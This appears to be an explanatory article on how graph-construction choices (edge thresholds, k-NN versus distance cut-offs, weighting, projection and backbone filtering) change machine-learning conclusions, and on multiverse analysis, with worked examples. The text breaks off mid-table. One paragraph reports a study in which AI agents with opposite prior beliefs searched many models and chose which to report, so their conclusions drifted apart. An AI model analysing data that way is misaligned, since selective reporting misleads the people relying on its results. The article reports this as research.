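# How choices in building a network change machine-learning conclusions, and how multiverse analysis tests them

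## From raw records to a network to a model's score

A network, or graph, is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. The nodes can be people, bank accounts, research papers or regions of the brain, and the edges can stand for messages, payments, citations or correlated activity. Machine-learning researchers use networks because a node's surroundings often carry information about it. For example, an account that trades mostly with known fraudsters is worth investigating. In many studies, the original records are emails, payments or scans, and an analyst turns them into a network by deciding which of them count as an edge.

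These decisions are construction choices. They include the edge rule (the condition two nodes must meet to share an edge), the edge weights, the period the network covers, and which edges to discard. Competent analysts can justify different choices, and those differences can change the model's score, sometimes by enough to change which of two models looks better. One response is multiverse analysis, in which the analyst declares a set of defensible choices, meaning choices that someone could have justified before seeing the result, then runs the same study under every combination and reports all the outcomes.

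Some networks leave little room for choice. In a molecule, for example, chemical bonds determine which atoms are connected. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls such graphs natural and distinguishes them from constructed graphs, such as one that links similar patients. Bahi warns that in constructed graphs, an arbitrary choice, such as the threshold for turning correlations in brain data into edges, "silently determines the result". Bahi counts social and communication networks as natural, but that seems too broad. A list of declared friends may come ready-made, but a network of who talks to whom needs a rule for how much talking counts as a connection.

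### Basic terms

An edge may have a weight, a number that measures the strength of the tie. The adjacency matrix stores the network as a square table with one row and one column per node. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight of the edge between nodes *i* and *j*, or zero if no edge connects them. In an unweighted network, every edge has a weight of 1. Nodes usually also have features, which are attributes such as a person's job title or the words in a paper.

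Two tasks are common. In node classification, some nodes have known labels and the model predicts the rest. In link prediction, the researcher hides some of the edges and the model scores pairs of nodes by how likely they are to share an edge. The edge rule shapes the model's input in both tasks, but in link prediction it also determines the correct answers.

The simplest score for node classification is accuracy, the share of nodes the model labels correctly. When one label is rare, as with fraud, researchers often prefer F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the model flags). To find out whether the network helped, researchers usually compare the model with a feature-only baseline, which gets the nodes' features but not the edges.

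Turning records into edges can involve more choices than these definitions suggest. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), for instance, Kipf and Welling used Cora, a collection of computer science papers, ignoring the direction of each citation and giving every link the same weight. NetKit, a software toolkit for classification in networks, distributes Cora papers as two networks, one with citation links only and one that adds links between papers with a shared author. Even an ordinary table of data can be turned into different graphs. *AutoGrable* (2026) describes joining each row to the rows most similar to it, or making the values into nodes too and joining each row to the values it contains.

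### Six people and two networks

A small invented example shows how far one such choice can reach. Persons 1, 2 and 3 have label A, and persons 4, 5 and 6 have label B. The raw records are counts of messages between them:

| Pair | 1–2 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 1–4 | 1–6 | 3–4 | 3–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The other pairs exchanged no messages. One analyst draws an edge between two people if they exchanged at least one message, while another requires at least five. The model is a fixed rule that needs no training. When one person's label is hidden, it predicts the majority label among that person's neighbours.

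| Person | True label | Neighbours (at least 1 message) | Prediction | Neighbours (at least 5 messages) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 (A), 4 (B), 6 (B) | B, wrong | 2 (A) | A, right |
| 2 | A | 1 (A), 3 (A) | A, right | 1 (A), 3 (A) | A, right |
| 3 | A | 2 (A), 4 (B), 6 (B) | B, wrong | 2 (A) | A, right |
| 4 | B | 1 (A), 3 (A), 5 (B) | A, wrong | 5 (B) | B, right |
| 5 | B | 4 (B), 6 (B) | B, right | 4 (B), 6 (B) | B, right |
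| 6 | B | 1 (A), 3 (A), 5 (B) | A, wrong | 5 (B) | B, right |

The rule gets 2 of 6 right on the first network and 6 of 6 on the second. Of the 36 messages, 30 passed between people with the same label and only 6 crossed between the groups. But those 6 were spread over four pairs, so the looser threshold turns them into as many edges as the other 30, which is why the rule does worse on the first network. Person 1's row of the adjacency matrix shows the same effect. Its message counts are 0, 8, 0, 2, 0, 2, which become 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 with a threshold of one and 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 with a threshold of five.

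Now suppose a feature-only baseline, working from job titles, say, gets 4 of 6 right. The first analyst reports that the network is worse than useless for this task. The second reports that it beats the features easily. Both have the same messages, the same people and the same model, and neither has made an error. (Other cut-offs, or votes weighted by message count, would give further results.)

The majority rule is a simplified version of a method that researchers use, the weighted-vote relational neighbour classifier, in which each neighbour's vote counts in proportion to the weight of the edge. *Network Sampling* (2012) used this classifier to study how sampling a network affects classification. In *Classification in Networked Data*, Macskassy and Provost (2007) found that very simple classifiers of this family do well enough to serve as regular baselines. They also found that selecting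 links plays a role much like selecting features in ordinary machine learning.

### What a graph neural network does with the edges

A graph neural network (GNN) replaces the vote with something it can train. It computes a representation of each node, which is a list of numbers, partly from the representations of the node's neighbours. One of the plainer layers comes from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, the paper that introduced a GNN called GraphSAGE:

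$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W \cdot \text{mean}\left(\{h_v^{(k-1)}\} \cup \{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after layer $k$, and the starting values $h_v^{(0)}$ are the node's features. $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. Each layer averages the numbers for the node and all its neighbours, multiplies the average by a matrix $W$, and passes the result through a simple function $\sigma$, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts $W$, which is the same for every node. A second layer repeats the step, which brings in information from neighbours of neighbours. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network does nearly the same, except that it scales each neighbour's contribution according to how many edges the two nodes have.

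The edge rule fixes $N(v)$ before training, and training never changes it. Suppose each person in the six-person data has a single feature that matches the label perfectly, 1 for the A's and 0 for the B's. On the five-message network, the averages are 1 for every A and 0 for every B. On the one-message network, persons 1, 3, 4 and 6 all get an average of 0.5, and no choice of $W$ can then tell them apart, though the features alone would have separated them. A second layer partly restores the separation. With $W$ set to 1, it gives persons 1 and 3 a value of 0.625 and persons 4 and 6 a value of 0.375. The harm a bad edge does therefore depends on the model as well as the network, and a score reflects both together.

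That makes scores hard to interpret. *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* (2026) notes that when software extracts a network from text, researchers often cannot tell whether a result comes from the learning model or from the quality of the graph. It therefore builds two networks from the same biomedical texts with different extraction methods and adds a third curated by experts, so that a researcher can hold the model fixed and change only the graph. *TACO-Graph* (2026) similarly compares 26 constructions of an Amazon Sports dataset. The GNN's node-classification scores differed clearly between groups of constructions, but the differences were smaller for question answering.

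### The chain in a published study

Hamilton and colleagues' Reddit experiment shows where an analyst's decisions enter a real study. The task was to predict which community, or subreddit, a post belongs to.

| Step | What the study did | Another choice an analyst could defend |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Posts from September 2014 in 50 large communities | Another month, or smaller communities as well |
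| Edge rule | Join two posts if the same user commented on both | Require two or more shared commenters |
| Weights | Every edge counts the same | Weight by the number of shared commenters |
| Time split | Train on the first 20 days, hold out the rest | Several splits across the month |
| Model | Two layers, sampling 25 and then 10 neighbours | More layers or larger samples |
| Score | F1 pooled over all communities | F1 averaged community by community |

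The resulting network had 232,965 posts, each with 492 neighbours on average, which makes about 57 million edges. Under the edge rule, one person who comments on 1,000 posts creates 499,500 edges. An analyst who considered such prolific commenters uninformative could reasonably have capped their contribution.

A classifier using the features alone had a pooled F1 of 0.585, which is the same as accuracy here because each post has one community. DeepWalk, a method that learned from the edges without the features, scored 0.324. The versions of GraphSAGE trained directly on the community labels scored between 0.930 and 0.954. From these scores, Hamilton and colleagues concluded that GraphSAGE beats the baselines by a wide margin.

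They gave every variant of GraphSAGE the same set of tuning options, which they settled on early using data they then discarded, so that no variant could win by extra tuning. The scores still come from only one network, though. A slightly stricter edge rule probably wouldn't change the conclusion when the gap is more than 30 points, but it could when the gap is one or two points, as it often is between GNNs.

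### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called this latitude researcher degrees of freedom, meaning the many decisions made while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude and which variables to control for. One of their examples closely resembles an edge threshold. In about 30 articles, they found researchers discarding reaction times as "too fast" at cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules. None of these rules is necessarily incorrect, so a researcher can justify any of them.

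To measure how much flexible analysis increases false positives, Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments in which no effect existed. A test at the usual significance level of 0.05 should then give a false positive 5% of the time. A researcher free to pick between two related outcome measures, or their average, got one 9.5% of the time. Adding three more choices (collecting extra data when the first test was not significant, controlling for gender or not, and dropping one of three conditions or not) raised the rate to 60.7%. That figure assumes the researcher tries all the options and keeps any that give a significant result.

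Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem can arise without such a search. A researcher may run only one analysis, in good faith, and still have chosen its details in light of the data. If the data had been different, another analysis would have seemed just as natural. They write this as $T(y; \varphi(y))$, where $T$ is the test, $y$ the data and $\varphi$ the set of choices about exclusion, coding and comparison. In a preregistered study $\varphi$ is fixed in advance, but here it depends on $y$. Because the researcher sees only one $y$, they don't notice that they are making choices.

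Many of Gelman and Loken's examples concern data preparation. One study reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink, and counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility. Another study, in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Gelman and Loken accepted that the clothing researchers had not tried many analyses in search of a result. But they argued that a pattern in pink alone, or over a different set of days, would have supported the same theory and led to a different paper.

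Gelman and Loken concede that their criticism can seem unfair, because nobody can know what these researchers would have done with data they never saw. They reply that a p-value is a statement about data that did not occur, so anyone who relies on one has to consider how those data would have been analyzed. They add that forking paths do the most harm when effects are small and measurements noisy, and would matter little when real differences and samples are large.

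The six-person data also has a forking path. Sorted by size, the message counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9. An analyst who plots them will see the gap between 2 and 6 and may well set the threshold at five and fit a single model. Different counts would have suggested a different threshold. If the analyst looked only at the counts, the labels did not affect the decision, and a significance test that shuffles the labels would still be valid. That would no longer hold if the analyst drew the network with the two groups in different colours, noticed that the ties with few messages all ran between the groups, and decided that those ties were noise. In both cases, the conclusion holds for a threshold of five and fails for a threshold of one.

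Random-seed variation and data leakage can also change a score, and both should be distinguished from the effects of how the network is built. Random-seed variation is the spread in scores when the same model trains on the same network from different random starting points. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.689 ± 0.017 over ten seeds for GraphSAGE on a network of Bitcoin transactions. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training. When Maganti exposed the model to edges from the test period, the score fell to 0.294, so leakage does not always raise a score.

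AI agents log every step of an analysis, so recent work with them gives an unusually close view of forking paths. For each of four disputed topics, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and question but opposite prior beliefs. Each agent fitted 100 candidate models over ten rounds and chose one to report, which is closer to a search than to the single analysis Gelman and Loken describe. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap between them widened with each round and again when they chose what to report. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 final reports. A majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40, though agreement among them was modest. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

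## Deciding what counts as an edge

Analysts mostly use four kinds of edge rule. A count threshold joins two nodes if the records show enough events between them, such as five messages. A distance cut-off joins two items if the measured difference between them is small enough. The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) joins each item to the *k* items most similar to it, even if those are very different from it. Finally, when the records connect nodes to other entities, such as companies to the agencies that fund them, the analyst can draw an edge to every related entity or only to the main one.

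k-NN needs a further decision, because item A can be one of B's nearest neighbours without B being one of A's. Maier, Hein and von Luxburg (2009), in *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters*, call the graph symmetric if one item listing the other is enough for an edge, and mutual if both must. Both versions are in current use. *G-NAC* (2026), a clustering method, builds the symmetric graph, while *Gaussian Rank-Based Neighborhood Degree for Graph Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2026) builds the mutual one.

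Suppose six items lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 9, 13 and 17:

| Edge rule | Edges | Resulting network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of 2 or less | 0–1, 0–2, 1–2 | One group of three, and three items with no edges |
| Distance of 4 or less | The same three, plus 9–13 and 13–17 | Two groups of three |
| Two nearest, mutual | The same five | Two groups of three |
| Two nearest, symmetric | The same five, plus 2–9 and 9–17 | One connected network |

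The edge between items 2 and 9 exists only in the symmetric graph. Item 9 has few items near it, so 2 is one of its two nearest neighbours, although 2 has closer neighbours. A distance cut-off applies the same threshold everywhere, so it can leave items in sparse regions with no edges. k-NN connects every item to some neighbours, even if they are not very similar to it.

*Variational limits of k-NN graph-based functionals on data clouds* (García Trillos, 2016) explains why practitioners often prefer k-NN. Its graphs are more regular, it works better on high-dimensional data, and it needs only the order of the distances, not their exact values. Mathematicians tend to find the distance cut-off easier to work with, because whether two items share an edge depends only on those two items. *EmbedOR* (2025), a method for visualizing data, therefore proves its theorems for distance cut-offs but uses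 k-NN in its experiments.

### Count thresholds in two email datasets

In *Inferring Relevant Social Networks from Interpersonal Communication*, De Choudhury, Mason and colleagues (2010) were among the first to vary a count threshold systematically and measure how it affected predictions. They used two sets of email records, each with a little over a million emails. One covered 19,817 people at a US university over two years, and the other 4,736 people in the emails of the energy company Enron between 1998 and 2002. The university data already reflected a choice to include only people who had sent at least one email in each of six semesters.

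They measured the strength of a tie by the geometric mean of the traffic in each direction:

$$w^{s}_{ij} = \sqrt{w_{ij}\, w_{ji}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of emails that person $i$ sends person $j$ per year. If one person sends 20 and gets 5 back, the tie has a strength of 10. If an administrator sends 400 and gets no reply, the strength is zero, so bulk mail creates no edges. Two people share an edge if the strength of their tie exceeds a threshold, which De Choudhury and colleagues varied from 0.5 to 50. The university network changed greatly over that range:

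| Threshold (emails per year) | Mean number of neighbours | Mean number of people within two steps | Mean clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.3 | 1,845.2 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 25.3 | 956.3 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 77.8 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 16.4 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.14 |

Earlier researchers had used thresholds of 0.5, 5 and 15, and De Choudhury and colleagues regard all three as defensible. Yet the average person in the network has about 39 contacts at a threshold of 0.5 and fewer than three at 15. De Choudhury and colleagues report a mean of 25.3 contacts at a threshold of 5, but this figure looks doubtful because they also report that about nine in ten edges are lost between thresholds of 1 and 5. The contrast between 0.5 and 15 does not depend on it.

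De Choudhury and colleagues then tested the networks on four prediction tasks. In two, a classifier predicted a person's status (student, faculty and so on) or gender from their position in the network and their neighbours' attributes. In the third, a linear model predicted how many emails a person would send in the next period. In the fourth, an algorithm divided the network into five communities, which the researchers compared with the university's schools. They could run only the status and future email tasks on the Enron records.

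In every task, some threshold above the minimum did best. At the university, the best thresholds, in reciprocated emails a year, were 5 for communities, 7.5 for status and future emails, and 10 for gender. At Enron, they were 7.5 or 10 for status and 2.5 or 7.5 for future emails. The lower number in each pair comes from a model that ignored the strength of ties. De Choudhury and colleagues summarize these results as a peak at 5 to 10, though the 2.5 falls outside that range. The best thresholds improved performance by up to about 30% over keeping every edge. Removing weak ties helped even when the model's features included the strength of each tie.

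As far as their description shows, they did not choose the threshold on separate data. For status and gender, they tuned the classifier's own settings by cross-validation within the training data, which held about 90% of people. They then scored the classifier on the other 10% at each threshold and picked the threshold with the best score. A peak picked this way is partly due to luck. Ten per cent of the university data is about 1,980 people, which gives an accuracy a standard error of roughly one percentage point. Luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 30%, but it could easily affect whether the peak falls at 7.5 or at 10.

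De Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the four tasks favour similar thresholds because they all depend on homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. They have no explanation for why the thresholds also agree between a university and an energy company, and allow that this may be a coincidence. Because the range of 5 to 10 emails a year comes from only two datasets, an analyst should not carry it over to other records. More generally, they propose choosing the definition of a tie by how well the resulting network predicts the outcome of interest. Like any other tuned setting, the threshold then needs validation data.

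That proposal is harder to follow when the aim is to explain how a network formed, because there may be no outcome to predict. *On the Interpretability of Thresholded Social Networks* (Tsur and Lazer, 2017) examined exponential random graph models, which estimate how strongly factors such as shared friends or a shared attribute affect whether two people have a tie. In their case study, small changes to the threshold greatly changed the estimates, and different ways of thresholding the same data led to opposing interpretations, which an analyst who built only one of those networks would not have seen.

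### k-NN and distance cut-offs on unlimited data

One might expect such disagreements to fade as data accumulate. Maier, von Luxburg and Hein (2011), in *How the result of graph clustering methods depends on the construction of the graph*, proved that for k-NN and distance cut-offs they need not. They studied clustering, in which an algorithm divides the nodes into groups without any labels. A common aim is to find the division into groups $A$ and $B$ with the lowest normalized cut:

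$$\text{NCut}(A,B) = \text{cut}(A,B)\left(\frac{1}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{1}{\text{vol}(B)}\right)$$

The cut is the total weight of the edges between the two groups. The volume of a group is the total weight of each node's edges, added up over all the nodes in the group. The normalized cut is low when few edges cross the boundary and neither group is tiny.

Suppose the items are random draws from a population with density $p$ in $d$ dimensions, and a flat boundary $S$ divides the space into two sides, $H^+$ and $H^-$. As the number of items $n$ grows, the normalized cut of that division, suitably rescaled, converges. On an unweighted k-NN graph the limit is, up to a constant factor,

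$$\int_S p^{\,1-1/d}(s)\,ds \left(\frac{1}{\int_{H^+} p(x)\,dx} + \frac{1}{\int_{H^-} p(x)\,dx}\right)$$

and on an unweighted graph with a distance cut-off it is

$$\int_S p^{2}(s)\,ds \left(\frac{1}{\int_{H^+} p^2(x)\,dx} + \frac{1}{\int_{H^-} p^2(x)\,dx}\right)$$

The exponents follow from counting edges. With a cut-off of $r$, the number of items close enough to the boundary to have a neighbour across it is proportional to $n p r$ per unit of boundary. Each of these items has a number of neighbours proportional to $n p r^d$, so the number of edges crossing the boundary is proportional to $n^2 p^2 r^{d+1}$, which contains the $p^2$. Under k-NN, the radius is the distance to an item's *k*-th neighbour, which is proportional to $(k/np)^{1/d}$ and so is shorter in crowded regions than in sparse ones. Substituting this for $r$ changes the exponent of $p$ from 2 to $2 - (d+1)/d$, which equals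 $1 - 1/d$.

The volumes differ for a similar reason. Under k-NN every item has roughly *k* edges, so a group's volume depends mainly on how many items it has. Under a distance cut-off, items in crowded regions have more edges, so a dense group has a larger volume than a sparse group with the same number of items.

The two rules therefore favor different boundaries. In two dimensions, halving the density along the boundary reduces the cut to 25% of its value under a distance cut-off, but only to about 71% under k-NN. In one dimension, the exponent for k-NN is zero, so the density at the boundary has no effect on the k-NN cut. The k-NN limit is then lowest at the median, where the two groups are equal in size, even if the median falls in the middle of a dense cluster.

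Maier and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data drawn from three bell-shaped clusters, which have 66%, 17% and 17% of the weight from left to right. The median lies to the left of the middle cluster, so k-NN groups that cluster with the one on the right. The distance cut-off puts the boundary between the middle and right-hand clusters, where the density is lowest. To test whether the effect appears in finite data, they drew samples of 2,000 points and applied spectral clustering, a standard method for finding divisions with a low normalized cut. They set the distance cut-off to the mean distance to the *k*-th neighbour to make the two graphs comparable.

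| Example | *k* | Disagreement between samples, k-NN | Disagreement between samples, distance cut-off | Disagreement between the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 30 | 0.05% | 0.03% | 35% |
| Two dimensions | 150 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 49% |

Each percentage is the share of points that two clusterings put in different groups, after matching the groups as well as possible. Two divisions into two groups can disagree on at most half the points, so 49% is almost the maximum. Because the disagreements between samples are small, an analyst who kept to one rule and repeated the study on fresh data would get nearly the same clusters each time, and could easily take that as evidence that the clusters were right.

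Maier and colleagues proved this result for a fixed, flat boundary, not for the best boundary that an algorithm could find. García Trillos later proved for k-NN that the best division of the graph converges to the best division of the population, with the same $p^{1-1/d}$ along the boundary. *Consistency of Cheeger and Ratio Graph Cuts* (2014) had already established convergence of the best divisions for distance cut-offs. The two rules can still produce the same clusters when their limits differ. Where a deep gap separates two groups of similar size and density, both rules should find it, and Maier and colleagues say they have little intuition about when the answers will differ in practice. Edge weights can also remove the disagreement. If the weights fall off with distance so quickly that they are negligible before either rule removes an edge, both graphs converge to the limit with $p^2$.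 The choice between mutual and symmetric k-NN does not affect the limit.

### Recent comparisons on text, heat and images

For text, the two rules can produce networks of very different sizes. In *Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts*, Pranjić, Koloski and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn each of 7,532 newsgroup posts into a list of 384 numbers, then looked for the sparsest connected network under each rule. The distance cut-off required about 1,009,000 edges, an average of 268 neighbours per post, while k-NN required about 29,000 edges with *k* = 5, an average of fewer than 8 neighbours per post. Raising the distance cut-off by 5% increased the number of edges by more than 60%, and lowering it by 5% broke the network into three pieces.

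Pranjić and colleagues did not cluster the posts with the distance cut-off, so their results do not establish which rule gives better clusters. They did test how much *k* matters, scoring from 0 to 100 how well the clusters match known topics. On arXiv paper titles, the score barely changed, from 37.9 at *k* = 3 to 39.5 at *k* = 20. On newsgroup subject lines, it rose from 14.7 to 42.1 over the same range. They attribute the low scores at small *k* to networks in many separate pieces, since spectral clustering works poorly on a network that already has as many pieces as the number of clusters it is meant to find. When they instead added the texts one at a time and linked each to its nearest neighbours among those already present, which guarantees a connected network, the score at *k* = 3 was 43.2.

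Their table also includes k-means, a clustering method that works directly on the lists of numbers and so serves as a feature-only baseline. On titles from Reddit, k-means scored 52.9, while spectral clustering on the ordinary k-NN graph scored 50.8 at *k* = 10 and 53.8 at *k* = 15. Building a network would therefore appear to make the clusters worse if an analyst tried only *k* = 10, but slightly better at *k* = 15.

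A sparser graph is not always better. *Real-Time Sensing of Inaccessible Physical Fields* (2026) describes a graph model that reconstructs conditions inside equipment such as a heat exchanger. Its mean error was 0.83% with k-NN and 135,000 edges, and 0.71% with a distance cut-off and 150,000 edges. Points had between 30 and 53 neighbours under k-NN but between 7 and 77 under the cut-off, and the model did better when points in the densest parts of the mesh had more neighbours. The same dependence on density separates the two limits in clustering, and here it favoured the cut-off. A modified k-NN rule that let the number of neighbours vary from 45 to 134 reduced the error further, to 0.58%, but used 270,000 edges.

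In other cases the edge rule matters less than what the nodes contain. In *Visual graphs for image classification*, Ibba (2026) turned small pictures of clothing into k-NN graphs of up to 50 nodes (*k* = 6), pruned them in three ways, and trained the same three-layer graph convolutional network on each version. For two ways of placing the nodes, the best and second-best edge rules were never more than 1.6 percentage points apart in accuracy. Replacing features from a pretrained vision model with simpler ones based on brightness gradients lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. The highest accuracy, 86.8%, came from the most severe pruning, which resembles a backbone filter and keeps only enough edges to hold the network together. The unpruned graph reached 86.2% with the same nodes and features.

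### Linking to every related entity or only the main one

The remaining edge rule has received less attention. Qi, Guo and Qi (2026), in *Detecting High-Potential SMEs with Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, tested it on a network of 124 research topics, 13 funding agencies and 32,268 small firms that had won a first-stage innovation grant. The task was to predict which firms would win a second-stage grant within five years. Many firms had won grants from several agencies or on several topics, so Qi and colleagues built the network in two ways, linking each firm either to all its topics and agencies or only to its most frequent ones.

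They trained two GNNs, called SME-HGT and R-GCN, and two feature-only baselines, a neural network (MLP) and a set of decision trees (XGBoost). Their main score was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a model ranks the firms that succeed above those that do not. The table gives means and standard deviations over five random seeds:

| Model | Uses edges | All topics and agencies | Main ones only |
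|---|---|---|---|
| SME-HGT | Yes | 0.606 ± 0.003 | 0.599 ± 0.004 |
| R-GCN | Yes | 0.607 ± 0.007 | 0.594 ± 0.010 |
| MLP | No | 0.557 ± 0.070 | 0.557 ± 0.070 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.628 ± 0.005 | 0.628 ± 0.005 |

Linking to everything raised SME-HGT's score by 0.007 and R-GCN's by 0.013. The baselines do not use the edges, and their scores did not change, which confirms that nothing else differed between the two runs. The GNNs swapped ranks, but the gaps between them were no larger than the variation between seeds. XGBoost came first with either network, so the choice of edges could not have changed which model to use.

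Another decision about edges had a larger effect on SME-HGT. Qi and colleagues had also directly joined firms that shared a main topic, with limits on the number of edges per topic and per firm. Removing those edges raised the score from 0.603 to 0.615, which is still below XGBoost's. They suggest that sharing a broad topic is little help in predicting a firm's prospects and that the extra edges mostly added noise. They measured this gain on the test set, so an analyst who dropped the edges because of it would need fresh data to find out how much the change helps.

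## Edge weights and the filtering of weak edges

Most edge rules start from a number, such as a count of messages or a similarity score. After deciding which pairs share an edge, the analyst can keep that number as a weight, discard it, or use it to remove edges that seem too weak to matter.

### What a weight can mean

An edge's weight may measure frequency, such as the number of passengers on an air route, or similarity, such as the share of keywords that two authors have in common. When software infers the edges, a weight may instead measure confidence, meaning how likely the edge is to exist. A weight of 0.2 means a slight resemblance in a similarity network, but in a confidence network it means the edge probably doesn't exist.

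Larger weights do not always mean stronger ties. In a guide to *backbone*, a software package for filtering networks, Neal (2022) distinguishes capacities, which are larger for stronger ties, from costs, which are larger for weaker ones. The package treats weights as capacities, so an analyst who gave it travel times would keep the slowest routes.

Dropping the weights can erase nearly everything a network contains. In *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks*, Nevin, Pileggi and colleagues (2025) joined politicians who used the same keywords in their tweets, and weighted each edge by how much the two sets of keywords overlapped. With single-word keywords, 864 of the 872 politicians each had an edge to all the other 863, so without weights nothing distinguishes one from another. Removing noisy keywords cut the total weight from 10,197 to 2,363 but did not remove a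 single edge. (The tweets are in many languages, so it is surprising that every pair shared a keyword, and some of these edges may have a weight of zero.)

In other networks, the pattern of edges already reflects the weights. Vital, Silva and Amancio (2025), in *Recovering link-weight structure in complex networks with weight-aware random walks*, computed node representations from random walks, which step repeatedly from a node to one of its neighbours. Representations from walks that took the weights into account reached correlations with the weights above 0.9 in some cases, while those from walks that ignored the weights mostly correlated poorly. The exception was a type of artificial network whose structure reflects distances between nodes, where even walks that ignored the weights recovered some information about them.

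### Projection

Many records connect two types of node, such as users and the websites they link to. Projection turns them into a network of one type, for example by joining two websites if at least one user linked to both. The Reddit network, which joins posts that share commenters, is a projection. If a matrix $B$ has a row for each website, a column for each user, and a 1 wherever the user linked to the site, then $BB^{T}$ gives how many users each pair of sites shares.

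The simplest weight for an edge between two sites is the number of users they share, but a user who links to hundreds of sites, like a prolific Reddit commenter, is weak evidence of a connection between any two of them. *The Impact of Projection and Backboning on Network Topologies* (Coscia and Rossi, 2019) compares this simple rule with three others. The hyperbolic rule divides each user's contribution by the number of sites that user links to. ProbS also divides by the number of users the site has, which gives a different weight in each direction, so Coscia and Rossi average the two. YCN, like ProbS, treats the weight as the outcome of a random walk between sites and users, but lets the walk continue indefinitely instead of stopping after two steps.

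The rules can differ on which of two edges is heavier. Suppose sites A and B have the same two users and no others, and each of those users links to 50 sites. Sites C and D have 50 users each but share only one, who links to no other site.

| Rule | Weight of A–B | Weight of C–D |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic | 2 × 1/50 = 0.04 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| ProbS | 0.04/2 = 0.02 | 0.5/50 = 0.01 |

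Edge A–B is heavier than C–D under the simple rule and ProbS, but lighter under the hyperbolic rule. A filter that removes the lighter edge would therefore remove C–D from the first two projections and A–B from the hyperbolic one.

### The global threshold and the disparity filter

Projections usually need filtering because they tend to link almost every pair of nodes. In an artificial example by Neal with 30 people and 75 events, every pair of people shared at least three events.

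A global threshold, such as the one De Choudhury and colleagues applied to emails, removes every edge whose weight is below a fixed value. It works badly when weights range over several orders of magnitude, because a small node may lose all its edges. Yassin, Haidar and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Tool for Backbone Extraction Techniques in Weighted Complex Networks*, applied a global threshold to passenger traffic between 382 US airports. Keeping the busiest 10% of routes left 63% of the airports with no routes, and keeping 30% left 14% with none.

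Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, proposed the disparity filter to avoid this. It judges each edge against the other edges of the same node. Suppose a node has $k$ edges with a total weight of $s$, and one of them has weight $w$. The filter asks how often that edge would get a share of at least $w/s$ if the node divided its total at random. Imagine cutting a stick of length 1 at $k-1$ random points, which leaves $k$ pieces. The first piece is longer than $w/s$ only if all $k-1$ cuts fall beyond that point, and the same probability holds for every other piece:

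$$p = \left(1 - \frac{w}{s}\right)^{k-1}$$

For a node with edges of weight 8, 1 and 1, the total is 10 and $k$ is 3. The first edge has $p = 0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the others have $p = 0.9^2 = 0.81$, so only the first passes at a significance level of 0.05. The filter repeats the test from the node at the other end of each edge and keeps any edge that passes at either end. It would keep one of the weight-1 edges, for example, if the node at the other end had only two further edges, each of weight 0.1, because $p$ there would be 0.03.

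That cannot happen when edge weights are counts. If every edge has a weight of at least 1, an edge of weight 1 can have at most a $1/k$ share of its node's total, and $p$ never falls below about 0.37. For an edge of weight 2, the limit is about 0.14. At the 0.05 level, the disparity filter therefore removes every pair with only one or two recorded events, much as a global threshold would. In Coscia and Rossi's Twitter data, so many edges had a weight of 1 that the analyst had to either drop them all or keep far too many.

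### The noise-corrected filter

In *Network Backboning with Noisy Data*, Coscia and Neffke (2017) object that the disparity filter considers one node at a time. A tie to a hub looks strong from a small node's side, even though almost everyone has ties to the hub. Their noise-corrected filter takes both nodes into account. It first computes the weight to expect if each node's activity went to others in proportion to how much they receive:

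$$E_{ij} = \frac{s_i\, s_j}{T}$$

Here $s_i$ is the total that node $i$ sends, $s_j$ the total that node $j$ receives, and $T$ the total for the whole network. The filter then divides the observed weight by $E_{ij}$ to get the lift, $L$, and rescales it as $(L-1)/(L+1)$, which is zero when the weight is as expected. It estimates the standard deviation of this rescaled value and keeps the edge only if the value is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above zero. Common choices are 1.28, 1.64 and 2.32, which correspond roughly to significance levels of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.

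Suppose a network contains 10,000 messages, of which an administrator receives 6,000 and a colleague receives 100. Someone sends 20 messages: 12 to the administrator, 4 to the colleague, and 2, 1 and 1 to three other people.

| Recipient | Messages | Disparity *p* (sender's side) | Expected messages | Lift | Rescaled lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 12 | 0.03 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Colleague | 4 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.90 |

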